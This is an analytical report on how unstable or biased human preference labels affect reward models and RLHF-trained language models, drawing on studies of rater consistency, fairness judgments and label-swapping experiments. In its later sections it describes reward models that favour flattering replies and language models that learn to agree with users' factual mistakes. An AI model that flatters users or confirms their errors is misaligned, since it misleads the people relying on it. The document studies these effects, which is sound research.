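Attention checks need an answer that nobody could reasonably dispute. The larger kidney study included a patient who would gain no years of life and was certain to reject the organ. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity* used pairs of identical responses. Both kidney studies dropped sessions in which a participant failed a check. A team that does the same should report the rate of changed answers with and without those sessions. If it trained its model on everyone's answers, the rate without them describes a better dataset than the one it used.

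Finally, the team should record the direction of each change to distinguish random flips from a systematic shift. If 75 answers change through random flips alone, between about 29 and 46 of them will usually go from "fair" to "unfair".

### Remembered answers and missing raters

A rater who remembers an earlier answer may repeat it to seem consistent, which would make the judgments look more stable than they are. Schwarz, Revilla and Weber (2020), in *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions*, tested how much people remember within one survey. They asked 115 students and former students how easily they dealt with problems in life, on a scale from 0 to 10. About 20 minutes and 127 questions later, they asked them to reproduce their answer, and 60% could.

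But people can reproduce an answer without remembering it, because their opinion is the same or because they guess well. The researchers therefore compared people who said they remembered their answer with people who said they did not. In the first group 66% were right, compared with 49% in the second. The researchers attribute the 17-point difference to memory. With so few people, the true difference could be anywhere from zero to about 36 points.

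How long memory effects last seems to depend on the questions asked in between. Schwarz and colleagues describe a 1990 study by van Meurs and Saris, which estimated that memory effects disappeared after 24 minutes if those questions were on a similar topic, but only after 80 minutes if they were not. They also describe an experiment that found no significant difference in reliability between health questionnaires repeated after two days and those repeated after two weeks.

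After four months, people remember few of their earlier answers. Rettig and Struminskaya analysed answers from 3,809 people in Germany, who claimed to remember their earlier answer in 31% of cases. They reproduced it correctly in 34% of those cases, compared with 27% of the cases in which they claimed no memory. This 7-point difference implies that memory explains correct answers in only about 2% of all cases. People were more likely to remember extreme answers, so memory may help them repeat strong opinions more than hesitant ones.

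A rater who has seen dozens of similar cases probably remembers less about any one of them. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) even found that annotators did not notice when their choices had been swapped. Still, very high stability on hard questions is worth checking, because the rater may be remembering earlier answers, applying a simple rule or consulting an AI model. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, suggests using unusual stability to detect labels that came from a model. The evidence is too limited to accuse anyone of cheating, since it comes from one expert who labelled three Sumerian myths twice, months apart, and divided the texts in much the same places but named the parts differently.

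Dropout probably also makes judgments look more stable than they are. The main analysis of the larger kidney study included only 29% of its participants, and people who keep coming back may be more careful than those who leave. Repeating questions within the first session offers a partial check, since it shows whether the people who later left were already less consistent than those who stayed.

Asking the same question again also fails to detect any bias that is the same on both occasions. For example, a landlord who always sides with landlords will give the same answer each time, so the repeat won't reveal the bias.

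### Fatigue or reflection

In the larger kidney study, the two groups with stable answers came to rely on fewer features over time. They may have tired and focused on one or two features to save effort, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot show which explanation is right, although the answer affects which of two conflicting judgments a model should follow. Raters may also get better at the task. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) had people label the same texts before and after their main work to study how their competence developed.

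Asking a third time helps to separate random flips from lasting changes. If a rater's first two answers differ, and each answer is an independent draw around the same usual view, the third is equally likely to match either of them, however stable the rater is. So if the team repeats the 75 changed questions, about half the raters would return to their first answer if the flips were random. If 60 keep their second answer, most of the changes have lasted, at least until then. The team should mix in some unchanged questions so that raters don't realise why they are seeing the changed ones again.

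Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, had participants rate the same six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five in three rounds, 6 to 8 days apart. The scale ran from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". Between the first two rounds, 8% to 20% of the 288 participants switched sides, depending on the dilemma. Because 54% of people switched on at least one dilemma and few switched on more than two, removing a few unreliable raters would not have solved the problem.

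The researchers conclude that the changes generally did not last, because the odds of switching were about five times as high for people who had switched before as for other participants. But only 12% of ratings switched sides between the second and third rounds, so by a rough calculation about a third of the people who had switched went back. That looks more like a mixture of random flips and lasting changes than random flips alone.

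They also asked participants whether they had changed their minds after thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them. People who said yes accounted for less than a fifth of the switches. This suggests that deliberate reconsideration was not the main cause, though people may not notice or remember every change of mind.

To test for fatigue, a team could randomly place some repeats near the start of the second session and others near the end. If answers change 10% of the time near the start and 20% near the end, tiredness is a likely cause, and shorter sessions should help. Detecting slower changes requires a longer study. In *When Friends' and Society's Expectations Collide*, students' moral decisions in their first and last years of college had a correlation of 0.53, so a developer can't use a two-week check to determine how well the same labels will represent the raters four years later.

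## Look for inconsistent labels in feedback data already collected

A team that inherits a dataset can't plan repeated questions, but it can check whether the answers depend on who gave them and look for cases where the same rater happened to score two nearly identical items. Few public datasets record fairness judgments, so most of the evidence on accidental repeats comes from ratings of harm and quality, which are different judgments.

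### Two comments and one moderator

In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) asked 1,000 lay raters to judge fairness in content moderation, meaning decisions about which comments a website deletes. They recruited half the raters from Mechanical Turk and half from Prolific, a similar site. Each rater judged 20 pairs of often toxic comments that differed only in the group they mentioned, such as two different religions. Raters could say that deleting only one of the comments would be unfair, or choose one of three answers that allowed different treatment. They also predicted how the average American would answer.

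The researchers chose 1,500 pairs on which earlier raters had disagreed strongly. They scored disagreement by squaring the share of raters who gave each answer, adding up the squares and subtracting the total from 1. If ten raters split six to four, the score is 1 − 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.48, and if they all agree, it is 0. The median score for raters' own views in the new data was 0.56, so the results apply to contentious cases.

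The next table shows one group's odds of allowing different treatment relative to another group's. A value below 1 means the first group more often wanted both comments treated alike.

| Raters compared | Own view | Predicted average view |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 38 or over, relative to under 38 | 0.85 | 1.27 |
| Independents, relative to Democrats | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Republicans, relative to Democrats | 1.10 (not significant) | 1.13 |
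| High school, relative to bachelor's degree | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| No high school, relative to bachelor's degree | 0.56 | 0.46 |

Most of these differences are moderate. For example, if 30% of raters with a bachelor's degree allowed different treatment, an odds ratio of 0.79 would mean that about 25% of those with a high school education did. Independents favored equal treatment more than supporters of either party did. Raters also insisted on equal treatment more often when the comments differed by gender than when they differed by race.

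Older raters were more likely to want the comments treated alike, but also more likely to think the average American would allow different treatment. (One sentence in the paper states the reverse, but it conflicts with the reported odds.) Raters' own views matched their predictions in 73% of answers from LGBTQ+ raters and 90% of answers from people over 67. Asking about the average American instead of the rater would therefore change about a quarter of the labels from the first group and a tenth of those from the second. If a dataset mixed the two questions without recording which one each label answered, raters would look inconsistent when they had only answered different questions.

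Lerner and colleagues then trained versions of the text classifier BERT on labels from different groups. Most of the available labels were predictions about the average American, so the classifiers learned those rather than raters' own views. The scores below are balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each of the two labels, so guessing would score 50%.

| Source of training labels | Tested on non-White raters' labels | Tested on White raters' labels |
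|---|---|---|
| Non-White raters | 55.6% | 58.1% |
| White raters | 58.4% | 66.5% |
| Everyone | 57.4% | 64.5% |

The classifier trained on White raters' labels predicted non-White raters' labels better than the one trained on non-White raters' own labels. The amount of data may be part of the reason, since there were about 1,600 White raters and 1,000 others. The source of the labels still mattered, because classifiers trained on labels from different sexes, races or age groups differed significantly in accuracy when the researchers tested them on everyone's labels.

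Finally, the researchers built an ensemble in which each group's classifier gets one vote on each pair, however many raters the group had. For eight of nine broad groups, the ensemble was more accurate than the single classifier trained on everyone, usually by about four points. When the researchers divided raters by sex, race, age and politics together, the ensemble was significantly better for 9 of the 24 combinations and significantly worse for none.

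The improvement may come from combining several models rather than from giving them equal votes. Combining models often improves predictions even when they all learned from the same data, and the gain here was larger for White raters (5.4 points) than for non-White raters (4.0 points). A fairer test would compare this ensemble with one whose classifiers were each trained on data from all raters.

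### Noise in scores for a kidney program

Each of these raters judged a pair only once. When raters don't repeat judgments, researchers sometimes assume a certain amount of noise. Telukunta, Rao and colleagues (2024) did so in *Learning Social Fairness Preferences from Non-Expert Stakeholder Opinions in Kidney Placement*, a study of a program that predicts whether a surgeon will accept a donated kidney for a patient.

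They recruited 85 people on Prolific and kept the answers from 75. Each case listed one donor and ten possible recipients, with the recipients' age, race and sex, the program's predictions and the surgeons' decisions. Participants scored the program's fairness from 1 to 7, first overall and then for older and younger recipients, for women and men, and for Black and other recipients.

The researchers wanted to infer which group fairness measures people care about. Their model assumes that each participant takes a weighted average of the gaps between groups on these measures, where each gap runs from −1 to 1 and 0 means no gap. Averages closer to zero give higher scores, from 7 for an average within 1/7 of zero to 1 for an average more than 6/7 away. An average of 0.5 gives a 4, but the model adds noise, so a participant with that average will sometimes answer 3 or 5. An algorithm searches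 for the single set of weights that best reproduces everyone's scores.

Nobody scored the same case twice, so the amount of noise in the model is an assumption. Having participants score some cases twice would show how much noise to assume. If one participant gives a 3 and another a 5, the model treats the difference as noise around shared weights, even if both are certain and weigh the measures differently. Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel, so a program with a gap of 0.5 on one measure and −0.5 on another would count as perfectly fair if the two measures had equal weight.

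### Searching for accidental repeats

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeats in two datasets that other researchers had collected for different purposes. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people born in 75 countries talked to 21 language models about topics they chose themselves, many of them controversial. They scored the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people in the US scored the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100.

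To find near-duplicates, Ghafouri and colleagues used a model that turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. They measured the similarity of each pair of prompts that the same rater had scored, where 1 means that the lists point in exactly the same direction. They kept pairs with a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody scored the same prompt twice. They called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points, which is about one standard deviation of the shifts in a rater's scores.

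| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Inconsistency rate of the median rater | 56.4% | 36.7% |
| Average gap between scores | 23.7 points | 16.3 points |

The PRISM figures conflict. If 80% of the pairs differed by less than 15 points, the rest would have to differ by nearly 60 points on average for the overall average to be 23.7. An appendix reports a different result for the same similarity threshold, in which 54.9% of 43,933 pairs are inconsistent. The average gap and the median rater's rate may come from that larger set.

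A more serious problem is that the search matched prompts but not replies. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM had the same reply. In the other 71, a rater gave different scores to different replies, which is what Kirk and colleagues had asked raters to do. The larger pool probably has the same problem, because raters saw up to four replies to each opening prompt. Its inconsistency rate is 54.0% for pairs with a similarity of at least 0.6 and 54.8% for identical prompts. If the inconsistencies came from unsteady judgments of the same material, one would expect the rate to fall as the material became more alike.

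### Four types of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues then narrowed the 136 pairs to 44 in which the prompt, reply and model were identical. The scores in these pairs differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average of 35. The researchers sorted the cases into four types, including the non-attitudes and constructed preferences described earlier. The third type is a measurement artefact, an answer that reflects a problem with the task, such as a score for a reply the rater did not read. The fourth is a genuine preference, which in these cases had not yet settled.

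| Type | Cases | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret answers with caution |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen raters |
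| Genuine preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be good, scored 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

The researchers classified 57% of the 44 cases of inconsistent feedback as non-attitudes, meaning that the person had no view, but this figure is weak evidence about fairness questions, which are nearly always about values. Only four of the cases involved ethical or political values, and none of those was a non-attitude. The researchers classified cases partly by their content, asking whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about it, and they counted all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes.

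The 44 cases also don't show how often people contradict themselves, because the researchers selected them for their large gaps. Kirk and colleagues examined identical replies that the same rater had scored more than once, without selecting for large gaps. They found a different set of 44 cases, with a median difference of 1 point and an average of 5.8. Most of these raters had received the same reply from two related models at once, so the small differences are better evidence of how precisely people place a slider than of whether their views last.

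Some of the large gaps may not be changes over time either. After the opening prompt, PRISM showed raters two replies from the same model side by side. If the model produced the same reply twice, the rater scored it twice on one screen, and the pair would pass Ghafouri and colleagues' filter. Four of their nine published examples include a score of exactly 50, the middle of the scale. Perhaps some raters moved one slider and left the other where it was. (The reply to "Hello" has three scores, so at least one must come from a different screen.)

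Different people disagreed much more about identical replies. In 40 cases, at least two people had scored the same reply to the same prompt, and the highest and lowest scores differed by 35.4 points on average. When a model answered "Does God exist?" with "yes", three people scored it 71, 17 and 17. Imprecise use of the slider can't explain a spread that large.

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks to tell the types apart: repeating an item later, rewording it, reversing the order of the replies, and comparing a rater's answers to different items about the same value. For example, someone who thinks a lender should ignore postcodes for car loans should probably say the same about mortgages. They link failing the first check to non-attitudes and failing the second to constructed preferences. This is a reasonable first guess, but a rater clicking at random would fail all four checks.

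### Prompts that only look alike

The 673 similar pairs in PluriHarms come from seven pairs of prompts, each scored by up to 100 people. To create the prompts, Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each of several thousand seed prompts, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful. The final 150 prompts include at most two versions of any seed. Two prompts from the same seed can therefore have similar wording but differ in harm by design.

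One researcher on Ghafouri and colleagues' team judged three pairs of prompts to be equivalent and four not to be. For the pairs judged equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points and another 12.5% by 16 to 30 points.

| Equivalent pair | Average harm scores | Gaps over 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app to find its weaknesses | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
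| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

The last two pairs have similar shares of large gaps, but only the reactor pair shows a systematic shift, with one wording scoring 15 points higher on average. For the app pair, increases and decreases nearly cancelled out, as they would if the flips were random.

The wording alone may not have caused the shift. The higher-scoring reactor prompt was about how to increase reactivity rapidly, while the other was about how to maximise power output, which sounds more like a production target. Only one of the app prompts included a statement that the researcher would not exploit the weaknesses. Under Ghafouri and colleagues' own criteria, an explicit safety purpose is a reason to rate a prompt less harmful. The 16.7% therefore probably overestimates the effect of wording, and it also includes careless answers.

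For the four pairs that differed in meaning, a gap is often the right answer. One prompt asked how to gain the trust of children under 12 online, and its partner asked about 14- to 16-year-olds. Another pair described cruelty to a cat, more graphically in one version. The researchers' classification makes it possible to separate the gaps of more than 15 points:

| Gap of more than 15 points | Ratings |
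|---|---|
| Prompts differed in meaning, and the rater scored the worse one higher | 106 |
| Prompts differed in meaning, and the rater scored the worse one lower | 31 |
| Prompts were equivalent | 82 |

Almost half of these 219 gaps are what one would expect from a careful rater. Leaving them out reduces the inconsistency rate from 35.7% to about 17%. (The original 240 also included gaps of exactly 15 points. The main text and the appendix define the categories differently, but only the appendix's definitions are compatible with that total.)

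Fairness data would have the same problem. A similarity score would probably miss a relevant fact such as Ana's stay in hospital, because the two versions of her case share almost every word.

### Strict raters and consistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues' most striking result is that removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts. This result uses a different measure of inconsistency, which doesn't involve near-duplicates. The researchers grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated

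inconsistency ratio = variance of a rater's scores within a theme / average variance of random sets of that rater's scores

The random sets have the same number of prompts as the theme. A ratio of 1 means that a rater's scores vary as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts, and raters with lower ratios count as more consistent. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. Across raters, the correlation between the ratio and the average harm score was −0.65. The researchers conclude that inconsistency makes harm judgments more lenient.

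The measure could produce part of this link. Suppose a strict rater scores five privacy prompts, ordered from mild to severe, at 95, 100, 100, 100 and 100, and a lenient rater scores them at 10, 20, 40, 70 and 95. Both might repeat their scores exactly next week, but the strict rater would look more consistent because their scores barely vary. On the 15-point test, too, anyone who scores everything near 100 automatically counts as consistent. Dividing by the variance of random sets corrects for this if the strict rater gives high scores to *all* prompts, but not if they give low scores to harmless prompts in other themes.

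To count flipped labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and called a prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Panels from the more consistent half of raters disagreed with panels drawn from all raters on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half disagreed with them on 11. The headline figure of 18.6% may combine the two counts, since 17 of 150 prompts is 11.3% and 28 of 150 is 18.7%. The filter also removed half of all raters, which is much more drastic than dropping a few unreliable ones.

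Some labels would flip no matter which raters the researchers removed. If 55% of raters consider a prompt harmful, the majority votes of two random panels of five will differ 48% of the time. Drawing many panels reduces this problem, but removing a random half of the raters and counting the flips would be a better check.

A flipped label also does not show which majority was right. One of the prompts that divided raters asked which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. A strict label might protect someone at risk but keep a nurse from getting an answer. PluriHarms has no correct answer for such a prompt, so a team that keeps only the "consistent" raters may just be choosing the stricter ones. Similarly, if raters of fairness data who side with lenders varied their scores more than those who side with borrowers, the filter would shift the labels towards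 borrowers without anyone deciding that it should.

Evidence also suggests that individual scores contain more than noise. Li and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4.1 a rater's scores for 100 prompts and had it predict that person's scores for the other 50. Its average error was 19.6 points, compared with 25.4 when it saw everyone's average scores instead. Part of the improvement may come from learning how a person uses the scale, but random scores would not have helped. Screening raters by demographic or psychological traits is unlikely to work either, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that these traits explained almost none of the variation in the inconsistency ratio.

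### Checking a fairness dataset

Harm and quality ratings don't measure fairness, since a rater may find a reply to Ana well written and harmless but unfair to her. PRISM and PluriHarms contain accidental near-repeats but no fairness ratings, while Lerner and colleagues asked about fairness but did not repeat their questions. None of these studies varied what a rater stood to gain or lose from a model's reply, so they can't show whether the large effects of passing or failing on Mechanical Turk would carry over to feedback on language models.

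A team with its own fairness data can avoid some of these problems by matching the whole item, including the question, the reply and any alternative shown beside it. It should also record whether the rater scored both items on one screen. Two people who cannot see the scores should then decide which pairs differ in a way relevant to fairness. For scores on a 100-point slider, Kirk and colleagues suggest counting differences smaller than 5 to 10 points as ties.

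Suppose the team finds 400 pairs of similar prompts with fairness scores, and the scores in 90 pairs (22.5%) differ by more than 15 points. The two readers decide that 150 pairs differ in a relevant fact, and these contain 60 of the 90 large gaps. The other 250 pairs contain 30, a rate of 12%. The team should compare that 12% with the rate for pairs of unrelated prompts scored by the same raters. If the rate for unrelated prompts is 60%, the raters are clearly responding to the content, but if it is 15%, they may be giving nearly everything the same score. If 25 of the 30 gaps are lower scores for the version that says "algorithm" instead of "analyst", the label on the decision-maker is probably shifting the judgments, and collecting more ratings with the same mix of labels will not remove the shift.

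## Work out what unstable labels do to the trained model

Random flips shrink the estimated difference between two replies but usually leave the right one with the higher score. A systematic shift can give the wrong reply the higher score, and collecting more labels then only makes the mistake look more certain. The Bradley-Terry formula is enough to work out both effects.

### Random flips

Suppose a share p of raters would choose reply A over reply B if nobody ever flipped, and each answer flips with probability e. A vote for A then comes either from someone who prefers A and did not flip, or from someone who prefers B and did:

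share of votes for A = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = (1 − 2e)p + e

With p = 80% and e = 15%, A gets 71% of the votes. It still wins, but its lead in score falls from 1.39 points to 0.90. As long as e is below 50%, flips move every share towards 50% but never past it.

A repeat check gives a rough value for e. In the invented check on questions like Ana's, 15% of answers changed, which corresponds to an e of about 8% if flips are independent and equally common for everyone.

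More labels make up for random flips. The number of votes needed to find the winner of a close pair grows with 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the flip rate, so a flip rate of 15% roughly doubles it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a simulation in which 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from their noiseless versions. The scaling trend from the noiseless experiments persisted with a slightly looser fit, and the researchers suspect that averaging out the noise takes extra comparisons.

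Flips do more harm when they are more common in some pairs than in others. Suppose raters compare A with B and C with B, but never A with C. Without flips, A would beat B 70% of the time and C would beat B 80% of the time. If 5% of answers flip in the first comparison and 30% in the second, perhaps because C is long and hard to read, the shares become 68% and 62%. Both replies still beat B, but a reward model fitted to these votes scores A above C, when without flips it would score C higher. Uneven flip rates are realistic, since people in the kidney studies changed their answers mostly when the choice was close.

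### A shift towards the rater's own side

Suppose reply A says that an online platform must pay for work it rejects, reply B says that it need not, and impartial raters would choose A 40% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model measures the gap between two scores in log-odds. The log-odds of choosing A are the natural logarithm of 40/60, or about −0.4.

Now suppose that 70% of the raters do such work, that the other 30% buy it, and that self-interest moves everyone's log-odds by 1 towards the reply that favours them. The workers' log-odds rise to 0.6, so 64% of them choose A. The buyers' log-odds fall to −1.4, so 20% of them choose A. A therefore gets 0.7 × 64% + 0.3 × 20% = 51% of the votes, although impartial raters would have preferred B.

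A would have a majority about 58% of the time with 101 votes, 74% with 1,001 and 98% with 10,001. Collecting more labels gives a more precise estimate of what this particular mix of raters prefers, but it doesn't correct the mix, which is the source of the problem.

With equal numbers of workers and buyers, A would get 42% and B would win, as it should. The share is slightly above 40% because averaging the two groups' shares moves the total towards 50%. This balance also depends on self-interest shifting both groups by the same amount. If it shifted the workers by 1.5 and the buyers by only 0.5, A would win with 52% despite the equal numbers. Unequal shifts are plausible, since failing on Mechanical Turk lowered some groups' ratings much more than others'.

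The same arithmetic applies to a rater who leans towards whichever reply is on the left. If software puts A on the left half the time, the lean helps A in half the comparisons and hurts it in the other half, so A again gets 42%. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves more generally that labels consistently flipped to one side can be treated as ordinary symmetric noise. But nobody can randomise which reply favours the workers, because that depends on what the replies say.

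The reward model's training data do not record that the 51% came from two groups. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when raters differ in ways the data do not record, Bradley-Terry training ranks replies by their Borda count, meaning their average probability of being preferred to the alternatives. Recruiting a different mix of raters can therefore change the ranking.

Prompts in which nobody has a stake may not dilute the effect much, because a reward model can learn one pattern for questions about pay and another for questions about recipes. A large workforce may not help much either. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) discusses whether distressing work could shift raters' choices. It does not measure such a shift in real data, but it calculates how shared working conditions would reduce the information raters provide. If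 1,000 raters work in clusters of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between answers in the same cluster, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation does not change the average shift, but it makes the shift harder to estimate.

### Rating points and log-odds

The size of the shift in the platform example is invented, so the example shows only that a shift of this size would be enough. Rating-scale results cannot give the real size. Failing lowered the Mechanical Turk workers' ratings by 1.03 points out of 7, but that is not a shift of 1.03 in log-odds. For example, two replies might have the same average rating until self-interest adds one point to one of them, with raters picking whichever seems fairer at the time. If the difference between the two ratings has a standard deviation of 1 point, raters pick the favoured reply 84% of the time, for a log-odds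 of 1.7. If the standard deviation is 3 points, they pick it only 63% of the time, for a log-odds of 0.5. A rater who is annoyed about losing might also mark both replies down by a point, which would not change the choice.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a reward model performed almost as well when researchers systematically shifted its training ratings to imitate a miscalibrated scale, but moderately worse when they made half the labels random. The shift probably did little harm because it was unrelated to the content of the replies, so the result doesn't show that raters who favour their own side would also do little harm.

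### How a small lead grows

During reinforcement learning, developers usually penalise the language model for moving too far from its starting version. In the idealised case, training multiplies the odds of producing A rather than B by exp(d/λ), where d is A's score minus B's and λ is the strength of the penalty. The next table applies this to the platform example with λ = 0.1, for a model that initially produces A and B equally often.

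| Labels | Votes for A | A's lead in score | A's share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial raters | 40% | −0.41 | 2% |
| Impartial raters, 15% random flips | 43% | −0.28 | 6% |
| Self-interest, equal numbers | 42% | −0.32 | 4% |
| Self-interest, A favours 70% | 51% | +0.04 | 60% |

Self-interested raters in groups of unequal size moved the vote by 11 percentage points and the model's output by 58. Real training stops short of this ideal, and a model chooses among far more than two replies, so the exact figures mean little. The results also depend heavily on the penalty. With λ = 1, A's share of the model's output would be 40% with impartial raters and 51% with the 70:30 mix, the same as its share of the votes.

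In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) simulated a bias of about the same size. They ended each reply in a dataset with a signature whose first name signalled a gender and a race, then had 60 simulated raters vote on pairs of replies. The raters' average bias towards each favoured attribute was about 1 in log-odds. After training with Direct Preference Optimization, a model that started out balanced gave the favoured attribute a probability of 0.96. The raters' biases varied in strength, but they did not cancel out because their average was so far from zero.

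Reward models can exaggerate biases in human labels. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 examples from a dataset used to train many reward models. When only one of two replies used a list or similar structure, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. In a separate test, preference models favoured the more structured of two otherwise similar replies 89.5% of the time. These figures are not directly comparable, because replies in the training data also differed in other ways. People in the separate test also liked structure nearly as much as the reward models did.

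The study also tested length, jargon, flattery and vagueness, and the results for all five features are better evidence of exaggeration. On the same test pairs, the average correlation between a feature and the preferred reply was +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people. The reward model had learned to score replies higher for features that people, if anything, slightly disliked.

Flattery is closer to the case of Ana, who asks whether the bank treated her unfairly and probably hopes for a yes. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) took many prompts containing a user's factual mistake, and for each one generated 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on about 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes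 N replies and the reward model picks one. A larger N made the chosen reply more likely to agree with the mistake on prompts where agreement scored higher, and less likely on the rest.

Shapira and colleagues also show that the average log-odds of the votes, rather than the number of wins, determines whether agreeing replies or corrections score higher on average. Suppose an agreeing reply gets 60% of the votes against nine of ten corrections, but only 2% against the tenth. It wins nine of the ten comparisons, yet its average log-odds is slightly below zero, so a reward model that fits these votes will on average score the corrections higher. A developer who reports only win rates could miss this.

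They conjecture that flattery will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, because that person may share the mistake. They did not test this, but if they are right, thumbs-up data from people asking about their own disputes is especially risky.

### Fifty raters and 200 swapped choices

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu tested both raters and reward models. To test raters, Wu recruited 50 people on Prolific, who each compared 20 pairs of AI replies from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. After some choices, participants saw one reply under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and had to explain why they had chosen it. Four times per person, the reply shown was the one they had rejected.

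Participants reported 18 of the 200 swaps, so they missed 91% (95% confidence interval 86% to 94%). Of the 50 participants, 39 missed all four of their swaps. Wu concludes that how raters are asked shapes their preferences, and that raters have little insight into this.

Their written explanations support a more modest conclusion:

| What the explanation referred to | Cases |
|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 |
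| The reply the person had really chosen | 69 |
| The swapped reply on the screen | 42 |
| Nothing specific, such as "Good response" | 71 |

In 69 cases, people gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they seem to have remembered something about it. Only 42 explanations clearly defended the reply the person had not chosen. Even the people who gave them may have had a good reason for their first choice and then trusted the page or assumed they had misclicked. Missing a swap does not prove that the first choice was arbitrary, and the experiment did not ask anyone to choose again.

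The 91% figure is not an error rate for labels, because in ordinary data collection the rater's first click is the label and nobody secretly reverses it. The result does suggest that asking raters to confirm or explain a recorded answer is a weak way to catch mistakes. Wu also reports that participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, but those labels came from other people, so this measures disagreement between raters, not instability.

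### Reward models trained on swapped labels

Next, Wu randomly swapped between 0% and 50% of the labels on 160,800 pairs from the same dataset and trained reward models on them. The models were based on DeBERTa, which has 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and Gemma-2, which has 2 billion. Wu measured the reward margin, which is the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected replies, and pairwise accuracy, which is the share of test pairs in which the chosen reply scored higher. Wu did not swap the test labels.

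The margin halved when 16.3% of labels were swapped for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. Accuracy changed much less, as the results for the smaller model show:

| Labels swapped | Accuracy lost | Test pairs with a different winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

The flip formula predicts most of this. For a close pair, it multiplies the lead in score by about 1 − 2e, so swapping a quarter of the labels should halve the lead. That prediction falls between the results for the two models. The replies stay in the same order, and accuracy depends only on that order.

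A smaller margin is not necessarily harmful. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) notes that multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect on training as changing the strength of the penalty. If flips shrank every margin by the same factor, a developer could compensate by using a weaker penalty.

The last column is more worrying because the model trained with 10% of labels swapped picked a different winner from the clean model on 11% of test pairs. Accuracy fell by less than one point because most of these changes cancelled out. Some of the changes may be unrelated to the swaps, though, since reward models trained from different random starting points can also disagree on close pairs.

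Which labels were wrong also mattered. Wu swapped the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins or the 30% with the largest. Swapping the close pairs nearly destroyed what both models had learned, while swapping the clear pairs left it largely intact. In the smaller model, the winner changed on 40% of test pairs after the close pairs were swapped and on 23% after the clear pairs were. This is surprising because in Bradley-Terry training, a label changes the scores more when it contradicts them more strongly, so one might expect wrong labels on clear pairs to do more damage.

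If the result holds for fairness data, it is worrying, because raters are least consistent on close pairs. But Wu reversed every label in the chosen 30%, whereas people judging the hard kidney pairs gave their usual answer about 86% of the time. Ordinary inconsistency would therefore leave most labels on close pairs unchanged.

In the last training experiment, Wu applied best-of-N selection to 200 prompts, with up to 64 replies each, and scored the selected replies with the clean reward model. Selection with the clean model raised this score by 0.335. The gain shrank as the share of swapped labels rose. It disappeared at 50%, as expected, because the labels then contain no information. But even the model trained on 50% swapped labels gave its own selections higher scores as N grew, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen steady improvement. This model's scores also tended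 to rise with reply length (rank correlation 0.39).

Other experiments confirm that accuracy can be a poor guide to the quality of the trained model's replies. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on a cleaned-up version of the same Anthropic data, with simulated flips that depended on features of the replies. With 10% of labels flipped, the accuracy of standard Direct Preference Optimization fell only from 98.9% to 93.5%, but the rate at which an AI judge preferred the trained model's replies to those of its starting version fell from 87% to 34%. The damage evidently depends heavily on the data, since on another dataset, UltraFeedback, the same share of flips reduced this win rate only from 67% to 60%, and it did not keep falling as the flips increased.

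Wu's reward models were small, and the larger one tolerated about twice as many swaps as the smaller. If that trend continues, the much bigger reward models that companies use may be more robust. The swaps also added to noise that was already in the original dataset.

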